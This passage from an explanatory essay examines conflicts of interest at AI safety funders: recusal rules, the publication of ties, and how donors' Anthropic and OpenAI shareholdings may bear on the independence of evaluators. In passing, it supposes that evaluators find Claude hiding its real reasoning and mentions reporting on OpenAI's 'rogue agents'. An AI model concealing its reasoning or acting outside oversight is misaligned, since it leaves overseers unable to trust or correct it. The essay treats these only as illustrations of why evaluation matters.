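The Main Track accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation, and the Freedom Track for $1,561,000. If SFF still applied its 2021 rule, Bourgon and Soares could answer questions about MIRI but could not give it any money, though the other ten Recommenders could. Mowshowitz pointed out in 2021 that being unable to fund an applicant matters less than people might think, because someone else will often fund it.

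The amounts fit this explanation. MIRI received about 11% of the money recommended by the Freedom Track, but only 0.3% of the money recommended by the Main Track. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, is a plausible supporter. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he puts MIRI in his highest confidence category and argues that it should have the money to pursue its own strategy, even where he disagrees. But outsiders can't tell how much of the $1,561,000 came from him.

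The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't state in its announcement who stepped aside from which decisions, but its recommendations for Lightcone suggest that the rule was still in force. In his guide, Mowshowitz calls Lightcone his top choice but declares a conflict because he sits on the board of its former parent organization. The Freedom Track recommended just $26,000 for Lightcone, compared with $1,245,000 from the Main Track. We would expect the Freedom Track's figure to be low if SFF had barred him from funding Lightcone. It isn't proof, since the Main Track's money would also have lowered the value he saw in giving Lightcone more.

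A Recommender who obeys the rule can still affect their own organization's grant through the S-process software. Suppose Ana runs a research lab that has applied, and she and another Recommender, Carla, have $100,000 each. Carla values the lab and a fellowship program equally, and as each receives money, her score for it falls at the same rate. If Ana gives her money to applicants that Carla isn't interested in, Carla splits her own budget evenly and the lab gets $50,000. But if Ana gives everything to the fellowship, Carla's score for it falls as Ana's money arrives, so Carla gives almost all of her money to the lab. The lab then gets about $100,000, twice as much, even if Ana supported the fellowship because she sincerely admires it. In a real round with twelve Recommenders and dozens of applicants, the effect would usually be much smaller.

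Recommenders can also talk freely to each other and to Tallinn outside the formal process. This helps them share information, but it makes it hard to ensure that someone with a conflict only answers questions. Two Recommenders who each lead an applicant could fund each other's organizations without breaking a rule against funding their own. There is no evidence of such a deal in 2025, and Mowshowitz thought his fellow Recommenders in 2021 had tried to cooperate honestly.

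Recusal may even have hurt MIRI. In 2025 the software included a simulated Recommender, which averaged all twelve Recommenders' scores and gave MIRI nothing. SFF's announcement does not explain how the average treated Recommenders who couldn't score an applicant. If the software counted Bourgon's and Soares's missing scores as zeros, MIRI's average would have been a sixth lower than if it had left them out.

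Part of MIRI's grant depended on other donors, which provided a partial check. SFF listed $1,392,000 of its recommendation for MIRI as a pledge to match other donations by December 31, 2025. The software factored in these outside donations, so it favored applicants who chose this kind of funding. MIRI (2025) then held its first fundraiser in six years and told donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI had received about $515,000 before December 25, leaving roughly two-thirds of the match unclaimed. It raised another $1.29 million in the last week and collected the full match.

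About 350 donors therefore gave MIRI $1.8 million of their own money, and Bourgon and Soares had no vote on those donations. But the donations weren't fully independent of SFF's pledge, because a matching offer attracts donors and some may have taken the pledge as a sign of quality.

Bourgon and Soares could settle at least part of the question by publishing their first and final scores. SFF lets Recommenders do this as long as they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. If their scores for MIRI were blank or zero throughout, this would show that they hadn't directly funded it, but not what they had told the other Recommenders.

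In 2026 SFF's operator, SFC, added another group of advisers, who may have different kinds of conflicts. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC asked organizations it had recommended for funding or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC wanted their help with grants that might do harm, and particularly valued advice from organizations working in the same area as the applicant. These organizations probably know the risks well, but they may compete with the applicant for money, staff or influence.

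SFC names four of the organizations that take part in the panel, and three of them had received recommendations in 2025: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Another five take part anonymously. SFC tells SFF's Recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative but not who gave them, so the Recommenders can't discount an opinion that comes from a rival. The panel has no veto, although SFC at first mistakenly described it as able to approve or block grants. The page about the panel doesn't mention a rule for members with conflicts.

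### Rules at larger institutions

Public science funders are often stricter about professional ties. The US National Institutes of Health can exclude an applicant's colleagues, coauthors and advisers because its large committees usually include someone else who can judge the work. The LTFF had few managers, so when one stepped aside, the fund might lose its only expert. Even on a large committee, recusal doesn't guarantee neutral decisions. At Sweden's medical research council, the remaining reviewers gave higher scores to applicants affiliated with a reviewer who had stepped aside.

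One reader of Habryka's draft recommended the system used by the Australian Public Service, which also applies to government grants. Officials report any real or apparent conflict to the head of their agency or a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a record. The record isn't public but is available if someone later complains. For a small fund, this would usually take only one exchange of emails. The system also prevents the person with the conflict from deciding how serious it is.

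The Mellon Foundation, a private funder of the arts and humanities, has a more formal policy. Its *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* (2023) requires trustees, officers and program officers to file a disclosure statement every year. If a conflict comes before the board or one of its committees, the person concerned may help gather information but must leave the room for the deliberation and the vote. The minutes must record the disclosure and the absence. The chief legal officer handles conflicts that don't need to go to the board.

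Of Mellon's rules, those on former employees would affect AI safety funders most. For 18 months after someone leaves, Mellon gives extra scrutiny to grants to the person's new employer, and it bans grants that would directly benefit former program staff financially. Under these rules, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood would have needed extra scrutiny because a Coefficient researcher had joined Redwood a few months earlier, but Coefficient would not necessarily have had to refuse it. People in AI safety change jobs often and good employers are few, so a complete ban on such grants could stop funders from supporting some of the best organizations.

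Mellon's definition of a relative doesn't include close friends or housemates, so those ties would fall under a more general clause about nonfinancial interests. AI safety funders pay more attention to their grantmakers' private lives, probably because grantmakers and grantees often live and socialize together. Mellon, however, has clearer rules about what people must do once they have a conflict.

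### Who enforces the rules?

At Coefficient Giving, failing to disclose a conflict can count against someone's job performance, but disclosing too much never does. This is a sensible way to encourage disclosure, because an unnecessary disclosure takes the legal team a few minutes, while a missing one could cost the funder millions of dollars.

Under the penalties EA Funds set out, the chair or the executive director could advise a manager to be more careful, issue a warning, or, in severe cases, remove the manager and have the grant money returned. Taking the money back would protect donors but could punish a grantee who had done nothing wrong and had already hired staff. Mellon can dismiss employees who break its policy. Habryka's draft listed no penalties, and Mowshowitz's account of SFF mentions none.

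None of the three AI safety funders appears to have published how many conflicts its grantmakers declare, how often they step aside or whether anyone has faced a penalty. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a strict policy is strictly applied. For example, Coefficient Giving's published summary is consistent with its lawyers taking investigators off a case every week or almost never.

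All of these rules also depend on grantmakers reporting their own conflicts. A funder usually learns about a friendship or an affair from the person who has it, and that person may have good reasons to keep it private. Grantmakers can also leave out a conflict honestly. For example, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who used to work for Ajeya Cotra, and now has to judge a grant to METR, might leave Cotra off the list because she doesn't think of her former boss as a mentor.

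Funders could catch more of these omissions by asking applicants the same question. Suppose grantmakers omit 20% of relevant ties and applicants omit 30%. If they forget independently, both will omit only 6%. The legal team could compare the two lists and ask about any differences before the investigation starts. This would work well for former jobs and forgotten collaborations, but much less well for a secret relationship, which both people would have the same reason to omit.

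## Should conflicts of interest be made public?

Colleagues or lawyers who know about a conflict can act on it, but donors, rejected applicants and other outsiders usually find out only if the funder publishes it. Open Philanthropy used to publish conflicts and the LTFF once planned to, but neither has a rule requiring it today.

### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships between its staff and grantees in its public grant write-ups. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few, including those about its OpenAI grant, that people had already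 discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. It also reserved the right to publish new ones when they might help others learn from its work.

Open Philanthropy was becoming less open in other ways too. It had stopped publishing in-depth write-ups by default in September 2016, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

A table by riceissa (2017), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, preserves some evidence of what disappeared. It was last updated on August 11, 2017, and has 88 entries covering at least 23 grants worth about $82 million in total. Six of these grants were for reducing risks from AI. These six had an average of 3.7 people on Open Philanthropy's side with a disclosed tie to the grantee, compared with 1.6 for the other 17 (counting unnamed people as one person per grant). The AI staff and advisers may have had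 more ties, or they may just have disclosed them more thoroughly. Outsiders can no longer make this comparison for new grants.

Open Philanthropy had separated from GiveWell two months before the change, but GiveWell still publishes its ties. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025, mentions a former staff member who had rented an apartment from a grantee's board member. It also describes a $150,000 grant to the research organization IDinsight in April 2020. GiveWell had already hired IDinsight's chief executive as its managing director, and his advice shaped the decision while he still worked for IDinsight. GiveWell can therefore disclose an awkward conflict without going into anyone's private life. But most of the ties it lists are professional, so it probably sacrifices less privacy than an AI safety funder would.

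The policy summary that Coefficient Giving now publishes covers only internal disclosure. It includes no commitment to publish a conflict together with the grant it concerns.

### The LTFF's plan to publish more

Habryka's 2020 draft policy for the LTFF instead favored disclosure. Managers would rarely recuse themselves, and they meant to make up for this partly by being very open about their conflicts. When the fund published a grant, it would disclose whether a manager who voted on it was the applicant's housemate or former partner, or whether the applicant employed that manager's partner or very close friend. The fund would generally keep recusals private.

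In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka said he wanted to publish conflicts for a while and then let donors say whether they thought the conflicts had led to any bad grants. Donors can object to a questionable grant they have read about, but it is much harder to show them what they lose when a fund turns down a good project because the fund's only expert on it stepped aside.

The plan did not cover rejected applicants, because the LTFF didn't publish who had applied. Habryka regretted that this left many decisions without accountability. The draft also counted grudges and rivalries as possible conflicts, and these would mostly lead to rejections, so a manager could vote against a competitor's project without donors hearing of it. One reader suggested sending rejected applicants a short write-up, including any conflicts, which they could publish.

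EA Funds' later internal policy no longer requires managers to mention conflicts and recusals in public reports, though they may. EA Funds also let grantees opt out of these reports, after several people said they weren't applying because they didn't want one. Opting out very rarely lowers the chance of funding for an individual or a new organization, but it may slightly lower the chance for an established one.

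The LTFF's public database lists the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. In their 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues also explain seven grants in more detail, including some disagreements among the managers. The managers declare no conflicts of interest in any of the seven explanations. They may have had none, or they may have chosen not to mention them. Zhang had become more doubtful about anonymous grants. He suspected that some grantees wanted anonymity only because having a public funder can be annoying, and thought this left everyone else less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

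EA Funds plans to keep using the database for the Transformative AI Fund and to explain a representative selection of grants in the fund's quarterly reports, but it has made no similar promise about conflicts of interest.

Optional disclosure does little to reassure readers. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, 20 of which involve a conflict, and managers choose to disclose five of these. Of the 95 grants with no disclosure, 15 still involve a conflict, so the chance that any one of them does falls only from 20% to about 16%. The managers who disclosed also receive all the criticism.

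### Arguments for and against publication

The case for publishing conflicts of interest depends partly on who gives the money. One reader of Habryka's draft compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, because it mainly advised a few people who could see private details and had considerable influence over it. The LTFF was more like a public company, whose many investors rely on what it publishes.

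Small donors can get some of this access through an evaluator, as they did when Giving What We Can examined Longview's files. But such evaluations are rare and go out of date. Giving What We Can doesn't think it can rely on its evaluation of the LTFF to judge that fund's successor, which has a new team and a different scope. The comparison with a private company also fits Coefficient Giving less well than it fitted Open Philanthropy in 2020. Coefficient Giving now advises dozens of other AI safety donors, and people who have never spoken to its staff may treat its grants as endorsements.

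The same reader trusted Open Philanthropy significantly less because of its silence, since any of its decisions might have been unfairly biased. Another reader proposed a "pub test", which asks whether the customers of an average pub would think the process looked legitimate. To pass, a fund would have to record every tie that a reasonable person might think had influenced a decision. This reader thought publishing them all would be too invasive, so they recommended confidential records like those of the Australian Public Service.

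A confidential record is useful once there is a complaint, but people can't complain about a tie they don't know about. A fund could also publish annual totals, for example that 12 of its 150 grants involved a serious conflict and that the manager stepped aside in nine of those cases. Donors would then know roughly how large the problem was without anyone losing privacy, though they would still have to trust that managers had declared their conflicts.

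The strongest argument against publication is that it exposes grantees as well as grantmakers. One reader doubted that information about past romantic relationships should ever be public. Some people might not apply for fear of exposure, and others might agree to disclosure because they needed the money and regret it later. Grantees who were in a dire financial situation or very early in their career would find it hardest to refuse, yet the draft made managers more likely to disclose ties to these grantees because the manager had so much power over them.

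Habryka thought that automatic recusal might put even more pressure on people, and that hiding the relationship was also bad. The fund showed its write-ups to grantees before publishing them, so a grantee could ask for changes or for a new vote without the manager who had the conflict. If the grant passed the new vote, the fund would not need to publish the conflict. But that manager might also be the applicant's strongest supporter. In the earlier example, where a housemate's high score just got a project over the threshold, a new vote would have protected the applicant's privacy but lost her the grant.

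A better compromise would be to publish that a manager had a serious personal conflict and whether they voted, without describing the relationship. EA Funds already lets managers declare conflicts internally without this detail. Donors would find it harder to judge how serious the conflict was, and in such a small community some people would guess the relationship. But donors could at least ask the fund how it had handled the case.

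Intimate detail can also distract readers. One reader pointed out that other institutions may have the same kinds of conflict but describe them as "important social relationships". A fund that mentions psychedelics then looks like the only one whose staff take drugs with grantees, although donors have learned nothing useful about how it compares with the others. Precise definitions can also make it awkward not to declare a relationship. If a manager must declare every close friendship, anyone left out can tell that the manager doesn't consider them a close friend.

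Habryka was uncomfortable judging a fund by such associations. He thought a fund could avoid a lot of criticism by having a vague policy or none at all, because a detailed policy shows that the fund has looked at the problem and can therefore be blamed. The OpenAI grant supports his point, since critics can still quote its disclosures nine years later, while grants whose disclosures Open Philanthropy removed are much harder to criticize. If all the main funders published conflicts in the same format, the most open funder would no longer look like the most conflicted.

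### Anonymous Recommenders at SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its recommendations but lets the people who make them stay anonymous. SFF reports that only six of its twelve Recommenders agreed to be named in 2024. In 2025, nine of twelve did. The three who stayed anonymous included one of the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track, which accounted for $13.99 million of that year's recommendations.

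Anonymity may protect Recommenders from lobbying and angry applicants, and may make it easier for them to give a friend's project a low score. But two Recommenders led MIRI, and outsiders could discover this only because both had agreed to be named. If an anonymous Recommender also leads an organization that is applying, the public can't know, so Recommenders who agree to be named face scrutiny that anonymous ones avoid.

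The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows Recommenders to publish their own scores. If both named Recommenders on the Freedom Track did so, readers could probably infer a lot about the third, though SFF discourages deliberate attempts to do this.

Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a recommendation, which SFF marks with an asterisk. This lets them distance themselves from a grant that a single enthusiast pushed through. In 2025 one Recommender disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, and at least two disendorsed $667,000 for Ovelle Bio. Together these were about 2% of the money SFF recommended. SFF doesn't publish who objected or why, so an asterisk could mean that a Recommender thought the project was dangerous or a waste of money, or suspected favoritism. The lack of an asterisk doesn't show that everyone approved either, since a Recommender can score an applicant at zero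 without disendorsing it.

The table compares what outsiders can see at each funder.

| Funder | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its grants and a summary of its conflict policy | Whether a particular grant involved a conflict |
| LTFF | Most grants, with reasons for some | Whether a missing disclosure means there was no conflict |
| SFF | Amounts by track, most Recommenders' names and disendorsements | Who the other Recommenders are, and who stepped aside |
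| GiveWell | Many ties by name, often with the person's role in the decision | Ties that staff didn't report or GiveWell didn't consider worth publishing |

Staff biographies and board pages can fill some of these gaps for professional ties, but seldom for friendships or past relationships.

### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict of interest.

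Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore left advisers with more money and estimators with less. The researchers suggested that advisers might exaggerate to offset the discount they expected, and might feel less guilty about it because they had given fair warning.

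A grantmaker could react in the same way. Suppose she thinks her housemate's project deserves a 3 on the ARM Fund's scale. She expects her colleagues to take a point off her score because the two live together, so she gives the project a 5 to be safe. If they do subtract a point, they will treat it as a 4, which is one point above her honest opinion.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. Voluntary disclosure also helped, because advisers could then show that they had nothing to disclose.

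Grantmakers can avoid some conflicts of interest but not others. A manager can't undo a five-year friendship with an applicant, and if nobody else at the fund understands the work, she can't easily hand over the decision either. Her position is then much like that of the advisers with the coin jars. But she can decline a paid job with a grantee, or let an equally qualified colleague handle a friend's application. The second set of experiments is the better guide to these cases, and she might avoid the conflict if she expects it to be made public.

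This would have been a problem for the LTFF's plan, because managers could keep a conflict private by recusing themselves. If they had behaved like the advisers in the second set of experiments, they would have recused themselves more often under the rule, sometimes when they were the only person who understood a project.

Neither study involved grantmakers, who have reputations to protect and colleagues who can question them. The estimators could check the advice only against their glimpse of the jar, whereas a grantmaker's colleagues can call more references or ask an outside specialist to read the application. Donors who read about a conflict after the fund has paid the grant can do little except trust the fund less next time. Publishing conflicts is therefore a poor substitute for getting a second opinion before the decision, though donors could learn from it whether the fund had asked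 for one.

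## What if the funder profits from the companies its grantees scrutinize?

When a grantmaker is friends with an applicant, it helps to get a second opinion from someone who isn't. A second opinion helps much less when the donor owns part of a company that the applicant investigates. Suppose our three-person group finds that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, hides its real reasoning, and then applies for renewal to a fund whose donor owns $2 billion of Anthropic shares. If the finding lowers the share price by 1%, the donor loses $20 million, fifty times the group's $400,000 grant. Even if the grantmaker recuses herself, the colleague who takes over gets his salary and grant budget from the same donor.

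The conflict exists whatever the donor does about it, even if the donor welcomes the finding or made the grant in the hope of getting it. Several of the largest AI safety donors have or have had a similar conflict.

### Who owns what

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that investors paid $83 a share in the offering, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later.

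Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide nearly all of Coefficient Giving's money, invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a nonvoting observer on its board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or whether the shares will pay for AI safety grants. According to a 2026 announcement by the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient Giving also has AI investments of its own and has committed future equity from them.

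Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an investigation published on Substack. Tallinn's role in the round was public at the time, but the investigation gives no figure for his current stake in Anthropic. It also contains mistakes, such as the claim that Coefficient Giving has distributed about $336 million to all causes since 2011, when the true figure is about $7 billion.

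Anthropic's founders and staff could soon become larger donors than either. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and Anthropic has promised matching donations of roughly $53 billion, both valued at $95 a share. If 2% of the employees' pledges and Anthropic's matches went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.5 billion, more than Coefficient's AI teams expected to grant in 2026.

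Little of this money is available yet. Most employees may have to wait up to 180 days after the offering to sell or give away their shares, and the founders up to a year. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns, but it has not fully explained how it will govern the fund.

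The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer connection, because it controls the company its wealth depends on. Earlier in 2026 it owned about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's $850 billion valuation. In September OpenAI was planning to list its shares. The foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion this year, and one of its main areas is AI resilience, which Coefficient Giving also funds. An evaluator who takes the foundation's money to study OpenAI's models is being paid by the organization that controls OpenAI.

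### Karnofsky and his wife's shares

Holden Karnofsky has both a personal and a financial tie to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported in February that the company had hired him, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of its co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found from Anthropic's filing that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. At $87.64 a share, Amodei's stake was worth about $21 billion.

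Karnofsky discussed this conflict publicly when he left Open Philanthropy's staff for the Carnegie Endowment, before he joined Anthropic. He said that it was significant and not going away, that his new role gave him no authority over grants, and that people would have to decide for themselves how much to discount his arguments. He also said he would have the world pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would mostly reduce the value of his wife's shares, if they affected it at all.

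At the time, Karnofsky's wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. Anthropic's listing has weakened this reason. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Founders have a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep at least 2% of their original shares, so Amodei could give away the other 98% without losing hers. Karnofsky's other reason still applies. He thought selling would do little to reduce his conflict, because he would still be married to the company's president.

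*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but says that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. That second claim is exaggerated, because Coefficient's disclosure rules cover its investigators' close friendships and financial interests. But the rules may not cover an investigator who merely admires Karnofsky and would rather not fund criticism of his new employer.

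### Who pays for tests of AI models?

Donors' stakes matter most for model evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, collected 75 public system cards, which are documents that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. It traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organization that carried it out, and then to that organization's funders.

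Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Outside evaluators get most of their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched at random.

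The researchers could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed grants could make the real network more or less concentrated than the map shows, depending on who made them. The map also depends on what developers choose to cite, so it would miss an outside test that a company left out of its system card. A count of evaluations doesn't show how much each one mattered. A company might cite ten routine tests by its own staff and one outside investigation that changed its plans.

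Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and tests models, is one example of this concentration. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000 that it has received. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, or 96% of the total value of listed donations with a stated amount. Tallinn and SFF gave another $1.2 million. Epoch has also worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but doesn't say how much each engagement paid. Before taking on such work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

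Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend if AI became very important, when its work would matter most. This may be prudent, but it means that both the grantee and its donors benefit when AI companies do well.

Even evaluators with independent funding need the companies' cooperation. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations usually happen because a company agrees to one or pays for it, and in both cases the company controls the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and the lowest level is the best that anyone currently achieves. So a funder may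 pay for an independent evaluation and still get a report that depends on what the company says about itself.

### How a donor's stake could affect evaluation

A donor's stake could influence what a grantmaker counts as useful criticism. Suppose our group could write one of two reports about its finding. One recommends a change to Claude's training, and Anthropic makes the change. The other argues that Anthropic should not have released the model, and Anthropic ignores it. When the grant comes up for renewal, the first report looks like a clear success because the grantmaker can point to a result. The second may be more important, but it has achieved nothing visible and would have cost the donor money if it had succeeded.

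This effect is a conjecture, and nobody appears to have compared how often funders that own shares in AI companies renew grants for the two kinds of work. A grantmaker with no financial interest might also prefer the first report, because it is easier to verify that a company changed its training than that an ignored warning was right.

The bias could also arise without anyone rejecting a critic. If thousands of Anthropic employees each give to research they respect, they may mostly support work that resembles their own. A group that wants to shut down the industry would then get little, even if no donor had thought about the share price. One forum writer who made this argument in 2026 suggested testing it by tracking for five years whether organizations that recommend binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The result would be useful evidence, but slow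 growth could also come from poor work or from the legal limits on lobbying by charities.

Self-censorship by grantees is also conjecture, and it is very hard to observe because it consists of things people don't write. If our group thinks there is a 10% chance that a harsh sentence will cost it a $400,000 renewal, the sentence has an expected cost of $40,000, while deleting it costs nothing. The group may therefore delete the sentence even if the donor isn't vindictive and might have been happy to read it, because it has no safe way to find out.

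There is somewhat more evidence that companies restrict evaluators by controlling their access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten these evaluators' independence. Those tensions are not evidence that a donor has silenced anyone.

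A company's value can also determine how much money its critics have. The estimated value of the shares that Anthropic and its employees have set aside for charity fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within a few days of the listing. The $12 billion difference would cover Coefficient's AI grants for about 12 years at the 2026 rate. No grantee lost money, because donors hadn't yet given the shares away, but a similar fall next year could reduce grants.

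Funders also lost a donor's fortune in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder's Future Fund had been making AI safety grants, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at about $32 million a year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that after the collapse, people tried to recover money the Future Fund had already paid out, which should not happen with donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares. A crash in the shares' value would mainly threaten future grants.

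The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI companies' value would reduce the budget for scrutiny just when scrutiny had become more necessary. This is conjecture, and whether it is right depends on why the value fell. If investors lost confidence after a serious accident, evaluators would have more work and less money. But if AI stopped improving, there might be fewer dangerous models to evaluate.

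Grantees' budgets can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to AI shares. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings, and Coefficient Giving's large grant came the next year. The filings don't explain the drop, which might only reflect the timing of a few large grants.

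### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI is a nonprofit that rates how twelve AI companies manage risk, using 65 criteria. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and that an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board comments on its methods. Anthropic has consistently come first in the ratings. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

But Anthropic's score has also fallen, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, then to the equivalent of 1.7. The investigation describes three downgrades, but these scores show only two, so the figures need checking against SaferAI's own publications. The last score is a conversion, apparently because SaferAI changed its scale, so some of the fall may come from the new method.

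If the figures are right, they are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Tallinn's money buys Anthropic ever better ratings. But they don't show that the ratings are unbiased. If SaferAI had always given Anthropic 0.3 points too many, the correct scores would be 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4, and Anthropic's rating would still have fallen by the same amount. Anthropic's first place is equally hard to interpret, because the company may have earned it.

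A better test is to check individual scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which appears to be SaferAI's work, gives OpenAI 25% on whether outsiders repeat its evaluations. It quotes the passages behind this score, in which OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing. Anyone can read them and disagree with the score. A rater who has never received money from Tallinn could also score all twelve companies on the same criteria without seeing SaferAI's results. A much smaller lead for Anthropic over OpenAI in the new ratings would be some reason to suspect favoritism, though honest raters may also read a vague promise differently.

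Even accurate scores of this kind would mostly measure what companies have promised in writing. A company with the best policy could still break it, and SaferAI would need information from inside the company to find out.

### Donors who fund their own critics

Shareholders sometimes fund work that could cost them a lot of money. One of SFF's larger recommendations in 2025 was for MIRI, which wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. If MIRI succeeded, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value. Tallinn had the final say, so he at least tolerated the recommendation. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its competitors are racing and should slow down.

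This is good evidence that neither man simply protects his investment. But a donor could find it easier to fund MIRI than our group. A worldwide halt is unlikely in the near future and would affect every AI company, so supporting the idea costs a shareholder little for now. But if we found that Claude hides its reasoning, Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI within a week.

Anthropic's critics have spoken publicly too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Public disagreement on this scale would be surprising if donors' stakes in the company had frightened most of the field into silence. It is weaker evidence that researchers who hope to receive donations from Anthropic employees next year feel free to criticize the company.

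Refusing money from people with AI shares would also leave a large gap. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30% to 40% of AI safety research funding, and another estimate from early 2025 puts its main donor's share of philanthropic funding above half. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith that organizations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it didn't have the same personal stakes as the AI companies' leaders. But Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, so Berger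 has a reason to stay on good terms with those executives.

Some grantees refuse certain money. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has used free access to the models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR has also found donors beyond the usual funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But METR still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and it could attract such a range of donors only after it had become well known. Our three researchers probably couldn't afford to be so selective.

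### Separating the money from the decision

Divestment is the most direct remedy, but giving shares away can leave a conflict of interest that selling them would remove. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit when they moved their stake to a nonprofit. If the nonprofit kept the shares, it will have more to spend when Anthropic does well, so a grantmaker that relies on its funding would still have a reason to protect the company. The couple could remove much of the doubt by naming the nonprofit and stating whether it funds anyone who evaluates Anthropic.

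Selling would remove the stake completely, but can cost charities a lot of money. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, its latest private funding round valued a share at about $59. A nonprofit that sold at that price would have had 29% less to give than one that sold at $83. But selling early would have protected the nonprofit if the price had fallen, and some donors may reasonably prefer a smaller budget that doesn't depend on one company. Anthropic's employees will face this choice only when the restrictions on selling end.

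Another possibility is a blind pooled fund, in which donors give up control of the money and grantees don't know whose donation they receive. Tech Policy Press published a related proposal for AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator would depend on a single company. Pooling would make it harder for Anthropic to punish our group for its finding. But pooling would work badly if contributions were voluntary, because a company that disliked the results could stop paying. Blindness would also be hard to maintain if most of the money came from one company's employees, since everyone in the field would know.

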